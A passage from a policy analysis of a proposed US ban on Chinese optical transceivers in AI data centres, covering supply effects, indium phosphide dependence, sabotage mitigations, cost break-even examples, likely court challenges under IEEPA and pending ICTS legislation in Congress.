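Estimates of Innolight's market share also differ. Counterpoint puts it at 27% of revenue in 2025, while Cignal AI puts it at 34% for the first quarter of 2026, or $2.6 billion of a $7.7 billion market. Cignal AI presents its figure as a correction to Reuters, which had used Counterpoint's. But Cignal AI's own figure for a year earlier was 25%, so the gap may only reflect Innolight's fast growth between the two periods.

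AI clusters mostly need the fastest modules, and the market for those is more concentrated. Innolight and Eoptolink together have more than 60% of the world market for modules that carry at least 800 gigabits per second, according to LightCounting data in The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*. Innolight earned 61.7% of its first-quarter revenue in the United States, which would be about $1.6 billion based on Cignal AI's revenue figure.

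### Who could replace the Chinese modules

If Chinese firms earn 60% of the revenue, other suppliers would have to sell two and a half times as much as they do now to replace them completely (100 ÷ 40 = 2.5). The American company Coherent is the closest to being able to help, with about 17% of the market according to Counterpoint, but Cignal AI notes that some of its factories are in China.

Lumentum, also American, earns only about 6% of the revenue from finished modules. It once left the module business and returned recently by buying Cloud Light. Its main strength is the lasers that other companies, including Chinese ones, put into their modules. A third American maker, Applied Optoelectronics, had $81 million of revenue from these components in the first quarter of 2026, about 3% of Innolight's. Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer that builds modules for other firms, could expand, but shortages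 were already keeping its shipments below demand.

Cignal AI expects the factory work to be the hardest part to scale up. Most high-end lasers already come from outside China, but manufacturers still have to assemble the modules, test them and get each customer to approve the production line. Counterpoint doubts that Western makers could absorb Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months, and Cignal AI thinks Fabrinet would need years.

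Buyers would be short of modules even without a ban. McKinsey's *Opportunities in networking optics* forecasts that production of 800-gigabit modules will fall 40 to 60% short of demand through 2027. It forecasts a 30 to 40% shortfall through 2029 for the next generation, which runs at 1.6 terabits per second.

In many markets, when one country bans a supplier's goods, those goods are sold elsewhere, which frees up other suppliers' goods for the country with the ban. That would help very little here, because American export controls on AI chips keep Chinese cloud companies on smaller clusters with slower modules. Counterpoint estimates that over 90% of leading Chinese makers' revenue from the fastest modules comes from abroad, mainly from American hyperscalers. No other group of buyers is large enough to swap suppliers with the hyperscalers.

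How soon operators would feel the shortage depends on what the FCC counts as a "new" model, since they could presumably keep buying approved ones. Cignal AI expects even a cheaper revision of an existing 800-gigabit module to count. Makers revise their products often, so a ban that covered revisions would start to affect operators quite quickly.

A much gentler version is also under consideration, according to two people quoted in The Business Times' *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech*. It would cover only modules that carry 3.2 terabits per second. Makers will not produce these in large numbers until 2028, and operators will not install them widely until 2029, so other suppliers would have time to build factories. Innolight would still lose valuable business, because Cignal AI expects it to be a leading maker of those modules. But in the meantime, operators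 could fill new sites with Chinese modules.

Non-Chinese suppliers would face some paperwork too. The FCC plans to ban all new foreign models and then exempt many non-Chinese makers, according to three people quoted in Business Standard. The FCC says such approvals now take 24 days on average (Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026)), so this should be a minor burden if the agency can handle the applications.

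The ban would cost and protect least if Chinese makers could get around it. Innolight has been adding capacity in Thailand and Indonesia, and uses the brand TeraHop for its business outside China. A rule that covered only modules made in China would let in those Innolight makes elsewhere, although Innolight would still control their firmware.

### The companies' case

On 13 August 2026, nine days after Reuters first reported the draft, the Information Technology Industry Council asked the FCC to "refrain from adding optical transceivers" to the Covered List. The trade association, whose members include hyperscalers and optics companies, also asked the agency not to list any foreign transceiver maker, according to ChinaTalk. The filing was mainly about delays to data centres. No individual company had filed comments on transceivers by 21 September.

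Within weeks of the Reuters report, Microsoft and several other companies met privately with officials from the National Security Council and the White House's science office to make their case. The companies and trade groups opposing the ban argued that it would slow data centre construction and could permanently damage the American lead over China in AI. John Miller of the trade association told Reuters that a ban could arguably halt the rollout.

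Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Cisco attended too. AsiaOne reports that the executives told officials American firms could need up to a decade to comply. This is far longer than the market analysts suggest, and Reuters' sources did not explain it. A ban on new models would not oblige anyone to remove old ones. The executives may have been thinking of building a supply chain without any Chinese materials, which could well take ten years. If they meant only the time needed to find other modules, a decade looks like a high starting figure for negotiation.

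The warning about delay is more credible, because Counterpoint and Cignal AI reached much the same view from their own market data. Counterpoint expects that import limits could delay new clusters by several quarters and raise the price of modules. For a hyperscaler, having thousands of expensive AI chips sit idle for six months would matter far more than paying a few hundred dollars extra per module.

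### New investment, and the Huawei precedent

The White House responds by pointing to investment that it credits to recent FCC bans. According to Steptoe, the FCC says that 71 companies have promised to invest $4.4 billion and create 4,700 jobs. But the companies made these promises in return for permission to keep importing other products, such as drones and routers. The promises don't show how quickly anyone could build a transceiver factory.

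Companies are also investing in American optics without a ban. In March 2026 Nvidia announced it would invest $2 billion each in Coherent and Lumentum, almost as much as the FCC's total. Lumentum is investing in a new factory, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Nvidia Invests US$4 Billion in Photonic Technology*. A ban could still assure investors that cheaper Chinese modules would not undercut them later, but only if they expected the ban to last. Cignal AI doubts that contract manufacturers would expect it to last, given how often Washington has reversed itself.

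Supporters of the ban also want to avoid having to remove equipment after it is installed, as small American telecoms carriers had to do with equipment from the Chinese makers Huawei and ZTE. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), the approved estimates for removing and replacing that equipment came to $4.98 billion. Congress at first provided only $1.9 billion, so carriers could claim back about 39.5% of their approved costs. In March 2025 the FCC borrowed the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury, and it repaid the loan by September 2026 with money from a sale of radio spectrum (Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026)).

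By mid-June 2026, more than five years after Congress first funded the work, carriers had certified 53 of 126 projects (42%) as complete, up from 13 the previous December (Broadband Breakfast, *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress*, 2026). Most carriers had a deadline of 8 May, and the FCC gave more time to most of those that missed it.

Cignal AI rejects the comparison with transceivers, partly because carriers only ever installed about $150 million of Huawei equipment in the United States. But if that figure is even roughly right, the approved removal costs are more than thirty times the value of the equipment. The ratio is inexact because the programme also covers ZTE's equipment and pays for replacements, labour and disposal. It still suggests that removing a small amount of equipment late can cost far more than never buying it.

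Transceivers should be much easier to remove than telecoms equipment, though, because changing one takes minutes. Carriers blamed their delays on lack of money, supply problems, labour shortages and bad weather, but only the supply and labour problems would delay a hyperscaler much. The same supply problem makes a ban expensive today. If Coherent and others expand as planned, removing Chinese modules in 2030 could cost less per module than avoiding them in 2027, although there would be more to remove.

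### Indium phosphide and rare earths

A ban on Chinese modules would make American buyers more dependent on companies that need Chinese materials. The most important of these materials is indium phosphide, the semiconductor used to make the modules' lasers. Silicon cannot easily replace it because, as ChinaTalk explains, silicon tends to release energy as heat rather than light.

China produced 70% of the world's indium in 2024 and has restricted exports of indium phosphide since February 2025, according to Mining Weekly's *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*. The average price of a six-inch indium phosphide wafer has since risen by 250%, to $5,000. AXT and the Japanese firm Sumitomo Electric together make almost 80% of the world's indium phosphide wafers. AXT, which makes most of its wafers in China, received its first export permits only in June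 2025 and still had a large backlog a year later.

AXT is Coherent's main supplier, whereas Lumentum buys mostly from two Japanese firms, Sumitomo and JX Advanced Metals. Beijing could therefore do the most damage to Coherent, the American company best placed to replace Chinese modules, just by processing permits slowly. Coherent's chief executive travelled to China with Trump in May 2026 partly to complain about such delays.

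Some of the companies that met White House officials warned that China might stop exporting indium phosphide altogether. Cignal AI adds that China's controls on rare earths could cut off the supply of optical isolators, the small parts that keep reflected light out of a laser.

China has already responded to the FCC's other bans. On 5 August 2026, the day after Reuters reported the transceiver draft, it put exports of drones and their parts to the United States under case-by-case review. It also barred the American company Compliance Testing LLC from doing business in China because the company had worked with the FCC. According to The Next Web, China presented these moves as a reply to earlier American measures, including the drone ban. In November it threatened countermeasures again, after the FCC voted to stop several Chinese telecoms companies from directly obtaining American phone numbers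 (BGR's *The Latest FCC Ban Is Going After Scam Callers*).

A complete halt to exports would also hurt China, because Innolight's modules contain lasers and optical chips from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric, which need indium phosphide too. Slow permits therefore seem more likely than a total ban. But Beijing would have less reason for restraint once the FCC had barred Innolight from new American sales.

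ChinaTalk concludes that an FCC rule on modules would not change the dependence on Chinese materials at the bottom of the supply chain. That is true, but the dependence matters less for sabotage than for supply, because a wafer has no firmware and nobody in Beijing can switch it off once Coherent has turned it into a laser in Texas. A ban would therefore reduce the risk that installed modules fail all at once, but increase the risk that new ones are hard to get.

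For a working data centre, that would be a good trade if the two risks were equally likely, because existing modules keep working through a shortage. But a shortage is more likely, since China has restricted exports of critical materials several times in recent years and nobody has shown that it has ever sabotaged a transceiver.

New sources of indium phosphide are coming. Coherent plans to double its wafer capacity in Texas in 2026 and more than double it again by the end of 2027. But a new plant usually takes two or three years to open, so a ban in 2026 would take effect before most of this capacity was available.

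### What could be done instead

Operators and the government have other ways to reduce the risk of sabotage. All of them leave gaps, but they leave different ones:

| Measure | What it would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware inspection | Hidden functions that reviewers can recognise | Later versions, and functions built into a chip |
| Firmware signing | Updates from an impostor | A bad update from the real maker |
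| Isolated networks | Live commands from outside | Timed functions, and updates that staff install |
| Operator-controlled updates | A bad update reaching every device at once | Anything already in the device on delivery |
| Mixed suppliers | The loss of every backup link | An attack on equipment from all the suppliers |
| Spares from another maker | A very long outage | The initial failure |
| A ban at critical sites only | Sabotage by Chinese suppliers at those sites | Sabotage everywhere else |
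| Subsidies for other makers | Future dependence, if buyers switch | Sabotage of anything already installed |

Isolating equipment from outside networks would reduce the sabotage risk most for inverters and cooling controllers, and little for transceivers, which have no outside connection of their own. An operator with limited time should therefore start with the power and cooling equipment, even though the debate in Washington is mostly about optical equipment.

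Signing would be much more useful if the maker did not hold the only key. A hyperscaler could require modules that install an update only if both the maker and an independent laboratory have signed it, and the laboratory would sign only after reading the code. Makers would dislike handing over their source code, but a customer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars has some power to insist. The lists of software and hardware that the FCC is considering would help a laboratory decide what to examine, though they would not block an attack.

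Mixing suppliers protects against sabotage only if at least one of them is beyond Beijing's reach. An operator that splits its orders between Innolight and Eoptolink is well protected against an accidental fault at one company, but hardly at all against an order from Beijing to both. If every important link had a non-Chinese backup, about half of the modules on those links would have to come from outside China, but only about a third of the world's supply does. One hyperscaler could do this, but they could not all do it at once.

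The cost of spares is easier to estimate. At an assumed $1,000 per module, a full set of spares for the site in the earlier example, where 200,000 modules fail at once, would cost $200 million. The roughly 7,400 needed to repair one large Nvidia cluster would cost only $7.4 million. The spares must come from a different maker, since modules from the same one could contain the same hidden function. During a shortage, keeping spares also leaves fewer modules for new data centres, so a small reserve for the most urgent services makes more sense than a full set.

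Limiting a ban to critical sites would greatly reduce the supply problem. In September 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive federal systems, according to The Business Times. Coherent and other makers could probably supply those systems without much delay to commercial projects.

But it is hard to decide in advance which commercial sites are critical. Under the priority access that the AI Action Plan proposes, the military could use buildings that no federal rule covers. The Defense Department could partly solve this by naming specific cloud regions in its contracts and requiring non-Chinese parts there.

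Subsidies would avoid most of the disruption, but they work slowly and must target the right stage of production. Coherent received a $50 million federal award for its Texas plant, on top of about $20 million in state and local funds (Converge Digest's *Coherent secures 50M CHIPS award to expand Texas InP fab*). The plant makes indium phosphide devices, so the award helps protect against Chinese retaliation. It does less to relieve the shortage of assembly and testing capacity, which is the main reason Western companies cannot replace Innolight today.

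### A break-even example

The value of a ban depends on how likely sabotage is without one. No public estimate of that likelihood exists, but we can work out how high it would have to be for a ban to be worth its cost.

Assume that avoiding Chinese parts adds $200 million to the cost of a site, and that sabotage would cost the site $2 billion. Both numbers are invented for the example. The ban pays for itself if:

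reduction in the chance of sabotage × $2 billion ≥ $200 million

So to break even, the ban has to lower the chance of sabotage over the site's lifetime by at least 10 percentage points, for example from 12% to 2%. If the chance was 5% to begin with, even a ban that eliminated the risk would save $100 million on average, half of what it cost.

Ten points is a demanding threshold but not an absurd one. A 10% chance over fifteen years is about 0.7% a year. Someone who expected a 20% chance of war over Taiwan in that time, and a 50% chance that Beijing would then disable the site through its Chinese parts, would put the risk at 10% (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). A ban that removed all of that risk would just meet the threshold.

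The answer changes a lot with the starting figures:

| Assumed extra cost | Assumed loss from sabotage | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $2 billion | 2.5 points |
| $200 million | $2 billion | 10 points |
| $500 million, including delays | $2 billion | 25 points |
| $200 million | $10 billion | 2 points |

Cheaper precautions make a ban harder to justify. Suppose the operator first spends $20 million on spares and better control of updates, and this cuts the loss from sabotage from $2 billion to $1 billion. A ban that lowers the chance of sabotage by 10 percentage points would then save $100 million on average, but cost $200 million. Anyone proposing a ban should therefore estimate its benefit for a site that has already taken these precautions.

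A ban may also reduce the risk less than it seems to, because an attacker who can't use a Chinese part may find another way in, as Volt Typhoon did through American products. If a ban lowered the chance of sabotage through transceivers by 10 percentage points but raised the chance of other attacks by 4, the net reduction would be 6 points.

The largest omission is that many sites could fail together. Suppose twenty sites use the same modules, and avoiding those modules would cost $4 billion in total. If each site's loss were separate, the combined loss would be $40 billion and the threshold would still be 10 points. But the twenty sites would compete for the same spares and technicians, and customers could not simply move their work to another site. If that raised the combined loss to $100 billion, a reduction of 4 points would be enough.

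Much of that loss would also fall on people who don't own the data centres, such as hospitals that use the cloud or soldiers who rely on it in a war. A hyperscaler has little commercial reason to count their losses when it chooses a transceiver. This is a good argument for government involvement, because a company could judge its own costs correctly and still take too much risk for the country. But if China retaliated against a ban by cutting off indium phosphide, the ban would also hurt companies that had never bought a Chinese module.

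The calculation also leaves out deterrence. If Beijing believed it could shut down American data centres on the first day of a war, it might be more willing to start one, so the value of removing Chinese parts would exceed the value of the repairs avoided. But a ban would also give Beijing less commercial reason to hold back, because Innolight would have fewer American sales to lose.

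## How well the emergency-law footing would hold in court

A company that thinks a data-centre rule costs too much could also sue to stop it. Nobody appears to have sued over the Kaspersky ban or the connected-vehicles rule, so it seems no court has ruled on Commerce's ICTS regulations. The most similar disputes were over President Trump's tariffs and his 2020 attempt to ban the Chinese video app TikTok, which also relied on IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind the ICTS regulations. The government lost both disputes, but for reasons that mostly don't apply to a ban on transceivers.

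### What the tariff ruling left in place

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, then taxed imports from almost every country. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" importation during an emergency, and the government argued that a tariff is one way to do that.

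Chief Justice Roberts answered for the majority that regulating is different from taxing. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. "Regulate" is one of nine verbs in the relevant clause of IEEPA, and none of the other eight concerns raising revenue.

Commerce's ICTS bans can rely on another of those verbs, "prohibit". The majority mentioned blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what IEEPA allows, and cited an earlier president's order against diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone. The three dissenters thought it odd that a president could block every import from China but not charge a $1 tariff on one. So all nine justices joined an opinion that treats import bans as part of the power. This very strongly suggests that the bans are allowed, but it isn't a formal ruling, because the majority said it was not trying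 to define the power's outer limits.

The statute's text also helps Commerce restrict equipment that is already running. In a separate opinion, Justice Kagan counted eleven kinds of dealing to which the nine verbs can apply, which makes 99 possible actions. One of the eleven is "use", so a ban on using a Chinese battery controller is among the 99. The weak point is still that a foreign party must have an interest in the property, and an owner who has paid in full could dispute that one does.

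The ruling does block one milder policy, in which Commerce would let operators keep buying Innolight's modules in return for a payment to the Treasury. That payment would look a lot like a tariff, so the government would need another statute, such as Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which requires an investigation first.

### Is a hardware ban a "major question"?

Challengers would probably also cite the major questions doctrine. It requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before using a power of extraordinary economic or political significance, especially one that nobody had previously found in an old law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the justices split three ways on the doctrine. Roberts and two others applied it to the tariffs, while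 Kagan and two others thought it unnecessary. The three dissenters thought that IEEPA's permission was clear enough, and also that the doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs.

Only three justices have applied the doctrine to IEEPA, and they stressed that tariffs fall under Congress's power to tax. They left open how they would treat other powers that touch on foreign affairs. Blocking imports is also a long-established use of the law, so a ban on new transceivers looks safe in court.

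A much wider rule, such as an order that every American data centre remove every part with a Chinese chip in it, would be easier to attack. It would be expensive and unprecedented, and it would mostly control what American companies do with their own property. Roberts's list of earlier major questions cases includes one with "billions of dollars in compliance costs", and Commerce's upper estimate for the whole ICTS programme is $20.3 billion a year. A court might well ask whether Congress meant to authorise such an order in 1977.

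### The exception that saved TikTok

In August 2020 Trump issued an order against TikTok under the same ICTS emergency that supports Commerce's rules today. Commerce then listed five kinds of business deal it would forbid, from distributing the app in app stores to hosting its data. Together, these bans would have shut TikTok down in the United States.

IEEPA contains two exceptions that got in the way. A president may not regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly":

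- personal communications that transfer nothing of value
- the import or export of "information or informational materials", in any format.

The act has exempted personal communications since it was passed. Congress added an exception for informational materials in 1988, through the Berman Amendment. According to the opinion in *Marland v. Trump*, it did so after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. Congress widened that exception in 1994 to cover newer media such as compact discs.

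The plaintiffs in *Marland*, three people who made TikTok videos, failed to get an emergency order in September 2020. They won an injunction a month later because the judge thought their videos were likely to count as informational materials (Davis Wright Tremaine, *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban*, 2021). Jeydel and Egan called this injunction against a president's emergency powers "extraordinary" (*An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, 2021). TikTok itself won a similar ruling that December (*TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020).

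The two judges used different tests for "indirectly". In *Marland*, Judge Wendy Beetlestone looked at the effect of the restrictions, which was to stop more than 100 million Americans from sharing videos on the app. In TikTok's own case, Judge Carl Nichols looked at the government's goal. He held that a rule regulates something indirectly if it aims at that thing through something else, and that an accidental burden is not enough. Commerce had banned only business deals, but it wrote in a memo that the purpose was to stop Americans' data from reaching China and Chinese propaganda from reaching Americans.

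A ban on Innolight's modules easily passes the test of effect, because the same videos and messages would travel through Coherent's modules instead and nobody would lose a way to communicate.

Nichols also discussed *Walsh v. Brady*, a 1991 appeal by a businessman who wanted to import political posters from Cuba. The court upheld restrictions on travel to Cuba, even though going there was a normal part of buying the posters, because travel was too remote from the import. A transceiver is about as remote from the messages that pass through it as travel was from importing the posters.

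Under Nichols's test, the outcome depends heavily on the reasons Commerce gives. He treated the government as regulating the flow of users' data to China, and found that much of this data consisted of protected communications. If Commerce justified a transceiver rule by the danger of data theft, it would give challengers an opening. If it cited only sabotage, the rule's goal would be to keep machines running, which has nothing to do with anyone's communications. Officials tend to list every danger together, which could weaken their case here.

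A judge also blocked Commerce's restrictions on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, according to O'Melveny's *Preliminary Injunctions Delay Implementation of Commerce Department Orders Targeting TikTok and WeChat*. That judge relied on the First Amendment's protection of speech. All of these were preliminary rulings by trial judges, so they do not bind other courts.

### Firmware updates and cloud services

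Firmware is harder to classify than the module that runs it. Commerce says that downloading a file from Shenzhen counts as importing it, and IEEPA protects the import of "any information", whatever the format. A company could therefore argue that a ban on Chinese firmware updates is an illegal ban on importing information.

The argument is clever but probably wrong. The statute's examples, such as films, artworks and news feeds, are things people read or look at, while firmware consists of instructions for a machine. Accepting the argument would also undo the ban on Kaspersky's updates and much of the software half of the car rule. But neither TikTok judge had to decide whether machine code is information in this sense, so the question is open.

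Restricting updates is Commerce's safest way to deal with installed equipment. If a court did accept the argument about firmware, Commerce would have to fall back on banning the equipment's use.

Restrictions on cloud services are much more vulnerable to legal challenge. Three of the five prohibitions that Nichols blocked were on services that keep an app online, namely hosting, content delivery and internet transit. He rejected the government's argument that it was only regulating deals between businesses. The government also argued that the exception did not cover TikTok's messages because the company profited from carrying them. He replied that telephone companies also profit from calls, which Congress protected.

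A ban on Chinese-run cloud services could take customers' websites and messages offline, at least for a while. Commerce could reasonably answer that customers can move to another cloud, whereas TikTok's users could not take the app's audience with them. But Commerce would not need that argument to defend a rule on switches and transceivers. It therefore made legal sense for Commerce to split its planned rule into one on cloud computing and another on networking equipment, whatever its reason for doing so.

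### An emergency in its eighth year

IEEPA applies only to an "unusual and extraordinary threat", and a company could argue that a risk the government has lived with since May 2019 is neither unusual nor extraordinary. The president must publish a renewal each year in the 90 days before the emergency's anniversary (Cabling Installation & Maintenance, *White House extends ICT supply chain emergency declaration*, 2023). Presidents have done so seven times, most recently on 11 May 2026, when the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026) extended the emergency until 15 May 2027.

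The notice is short. It says that certain ICTS transactions can let someone exploit weaknesses in the supply chain, with "potentially catastrophic effects", and that the threat continues. It cites no incident and doesn't mention data centres.

Judges have been very reluctant to second-guess a president's emergency declaration, so this one could survive even if its basis looks thin. The tariff case gave the Supreme Court a good opportunity to question a declaration, because Trump himself had called the trade deficits behind one of his emergencies "large and persistent", which hardly describes something unusual. The government claimed that no court could review the declaration, and the justices decided the case without settling that claim. In the part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, Roberts complained that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still running, including one from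 the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. He used this as a reason to read the president's powers carefully and did not suggest that the old emergencies were invalid.

A hidden switch in a data centre could also remain an extraordinary threat for many years. A sudden end to the emergency is a more realistic danger for Commerce than a lawsuit over it. A president who wanted a trade deal badly enough could let the emergency lapse in May 2027 by not issuing a renewal notice.

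### Reasons, deference and secret evidence

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside agency decisions that are not properly reasoned. Commerce has already lost once on this ground. According to *Another Court Loss for President’s TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*, from the law firm Wiley, Judge Nichols found that the department had probably broken the act by failing to consider workable alternatives to the TikTok ban.

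The best argument against a transceiver rule seems to be that milder measures might be enough. The alternatives are well known, from operator-controlled updates to a ban at critical sites only. Commerce's ICTS rules no longer mention the "least restrictive means", but the department would still have to explain why these alternatives were not good enough. It did this fairly well in the Kaspersky case, where it answered the company's proposals one by one. For transceivers, it would need a good answer to Cignal AI's point that the modules have no outside connection of their own. If Commerce lost, it could write a better explanation and issue the rule again.

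A company might also claim that the security reasons were a pretext, citing reports that the administration shelved the data-centre rule to protect its truce with Beijing. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2019, when it stopped Commerce from adding a citizenship question to the census because the stated reason seemed contrived. But delaying a measure for diplomatic reasons does not show that the risk is invented, and judges normally look only at the record the agency compiled.

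Judges have also had less reason to defer to Commerce's reading of the law since June 2024, when the Supreme Court told them in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. Previously they had accepted any reasonable reading by the agency. For a hardware rule, the phrase most open to challenge is "any interest". Commerce reads it as an interest of any nature whatsoever, and a judge could now decide that a standard firmware licence is too slight to count. The change is limited, though, because judges could already reject an agency's reading, as Nichols did in 2020 with the Treasury's reading of the informational-materials exception. They can also still defer to the government's view of how dangerous a component is.

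Secret evidence is less of a problem for Commerce than it sounds. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. A federal appeals court held that due process entitled the company to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. The ICTS procedure is roughly consistent with that ruling. Kaspersky received an initial determination in October 2023 and could dispute the facts and propose safeguards, according to the National Law Review. A hyperscaler would have a stronger due process complaint if Commerce notified only the supplier and then ordered the hyperscaler to switch off equipment it owned.

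Vagueness makes planning harder but is a weak ground for a lawsuit, because companies face penalties only after Commerce has published a decision or rule. A class rule with loose definitions would be easier to challenge on this ground.

TikTok also claimed that the ban took its property without compensation, but Nichols did not need to decide that claim. If Commerce ordered an owner to scrap working equipment, the owner could make a stronger claim of this kind than a supplier that had lost only future sales. Even if the owner won, the government would usually have to pay compensation, and the order would stand.

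### What a company could win, and when

A good legal argument may not help a company in time. To get a rule suspended before trial, a company has to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and courts don't usually count lost money as irreparable. TikTok's users stood to lose a community of more than 100 million people, whereas a cloud company that has to buy more expensive transceivers mostly stands to lose money. A long delay to a new site might still persuade some judges that the harm is irreparable.

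The tariff litigation shows how slow even a winning case can be. Trump announced the first tariffs on 1 February 2025, and the challengers won in the lower courts. But those courts put their rulings on hold, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled, more than a year after the announcement. After a year under a transceiver ban, the hyperscalers would have signed contracts with other suppliers, and a victory would be worth much less to them and to Innolight.

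The ratings below are judgements of how each challenge would fare against two possible rules. No court has tested any of these challenges against an ICTS hardware rule.

| Challenge | Against a ban on importing new Chinese transceivers | Against an order to stop using installed Chinese equipment |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA gives no such power | Very weak | Fairly strong if the maker has no remaining interest, otherwise weak |
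| Major questions doctrine | Weak | Moderate if the order is very broad |
| Informational materials and personal communications | Weak, if Commerce relies on sabotage and not data theft | Weak for hardware, open for firmware, strong for some cloud services |
| No unusual and extraordinary threat | Weak | Weak |
| Poor reasoning or ignored alternatives | The strongest, but Commerce could try again | Strong, because operators have more alternatives to propose |
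| Due process and secret evidence | Weak if Commerce follows its procedure | Moderate if Commerce does not notify the owner |
| Vagueness | Weak | Weak, unless the definitions are loose |
| Taking of property | Very weak | Open, and likely to bring money at most |

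## Should Congress write the power into statute?

Congress could settle many of these legal questions by putting Commerce's ICTS power into an act of its own. Members of both parties have proposed this and call it "codification", but the word covers four different things:

- Establishing the office. The law would require Commerce to have an OICTS, which exists now only because the department chose to create one.
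- Granting a standing power. Commerce could restrict foreign-exposed hardware without a declared emergency.
- Ordering a restriction. Congress would name equipment or suppliers, and an agency would have to keep them out.
- Limiting discretion. Congress would define terms such as "undue risk", fix the list of adversaries or require published reasons.

A senator could reasonably support any one of these and oppose the rest, because they solve different problems.

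| What Congress would do | Problem it could solve | Problem it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the office | A secretary could close the office or scatter its staff | The office might do nothing |
| Grant a standing power | The emergency could lapse, or a court could read IEEPA narrowly | The administration might not want to use the power |
| Order a restriction | An unwilling administration could delay for years | Congress might name the wrong parts |
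| Limit discretion | Companies can't predict what Commerce will restrict | Tight limits could leave a real danger out of reach |

### Slotkin's bill

In June 2025 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced S. 2040, the *Connected Vehicle National Security Review Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would establish OICTS in law. The bill's new power would apply only to technology used in a connected vehicle. Commerce's existing powers under Executive Order 13873 would stay as they are, so any restriction on a transceiver or a battery controller in a data centre would still depend on a national emergency that has to be renewed every year.

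Slotkin's vehicle bill would let Commerce subpoena documents, require a company to leave out a component, ban a transaction, or write a class rule after public comment. A new assistant secretary, confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the office. The office's head could hire people without the usual civil-service procedure for ranking candidates, which would help the office recruit the engineers it needs.

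One of Slotkin's ideas would be worth copying for data centres. The Director of National Intelligence would have to assess supply-chain risks within 180 days and every year after that, then give Congress an unclassified version. Only company names could go into a classified annex. This would at least produce a public assessment that engineers could dispute.

The bill also imposes a weak duty. If the secretary finds an undue risk, he or she must reduce it or ban the transaction. But the secretary decides whether to look for a risk, and has no deadline.

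The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and seems to have stopped there. Congress.wiki lists it under a broader title, the *Information and Communications Technology and Services National Security Review Act*, and shows no progress after the day Slotkin introduced it.

### Scott and Hagerty's bill

That committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, and Bill Hagerty of Tennessee, both Republicans, later introduced their own bill, S. 4882, on 24 June 2026. The *ICTS Supply Chain Security Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers ICTS of every kind, so Commerce could use it on data-centre equipment.

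The discussion draft in the Senate Banking Committee's *The ICTS Supply Chain Security Act* (2026) copies much of the executive order, including its three kinds of risk, but changes several important things around them:

| | Commerce's power now | Scott and Hagerty's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | Required, with a yearly renewal | Not required |
| Foreign interest in the property | Required | Not required |
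| List of adversaries | The secretary can add to it | Five countries, fixed in the act |
| Administrative Procedure Act | Applies | Does not apply, except to civil penalties |
| Highest civil penalty | $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction's value | $1.5 million or five times the transaction's value |
| End date | When a president lets the emergency lapse | Five years after enactment |

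The change to the foreign-interest requirement matters most for equipment already running, because an owner who has paid in full could no longer use that requirement as a defence. The draft covers any use of the technology by anyone under American jurisdiction, regardless of earlier contracts.

The higher penalty would be a serious threat to a large buyer. A company that went ahead with a banned $50 million purchase of transceivers could owe $250 million, compared with $100 million today.

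Scott and Hagerty also tried to avoid another TikTok case. Their draft exempts expressive material, and adds podcasts, blogs and social media posts to IEEPA's older examples. A restriction would violate this exemption only if the government intended it to block such material, a test similar to the one Judge Nichols used in TikTok's case. The exemption seems unlikely to limit a hardware rule, because firmware isn't expressive. But the draft also incorporates IEEPA's own exceptions by reference, so it leaves open whether a firmware update counts as exempt "information".

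A separate exception covers transactions meant to give the public access to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Some baseboard management controllers run open-source firmware. A Chinese company could publish such firmware freely, but Commerce could still restrict servers the company sold with it installed, because selling a server isn't the same as publishing code.

In *Scott, Hagerty Introduce Bill to Secure U.S. Technology Supply Chains* (2026), the Senate Banking Committee promises "clear, durable authority" over the technology that supports American AI. "Durable" overstates it, because the law would expire after five years, and the emergency power it is meant to improve on has already lasted seven. Commerce would keep that older power, so it could still use it after the act expired if presidents had kept renewing the emergency.

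The easiest way to pass a bill like this is to attach it to the yearly defence authorisation act, which Congress nearly always passes. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators were still working on the 2027 version in late November. Scott endorsed some measures for it on 3 December, but Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) mentions only export controls on advanced chips.

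### The RESTRICT Act

Congress has tried and failed to give Commerce a broad standing power. In March 2023 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Thune, a Republican, introduced the RESTRICT Act. It would have let Commerce review and ban technology in which a foreign adversary had an interest, including popular apps, without relying on IEEPA. The bill was partly a response to the TikTok rulings, which rested on exceptions in IEEPA that the new power would not have included. The White House endorsed the bill the day it was introduced, and more than twenty senators eventually signed on.

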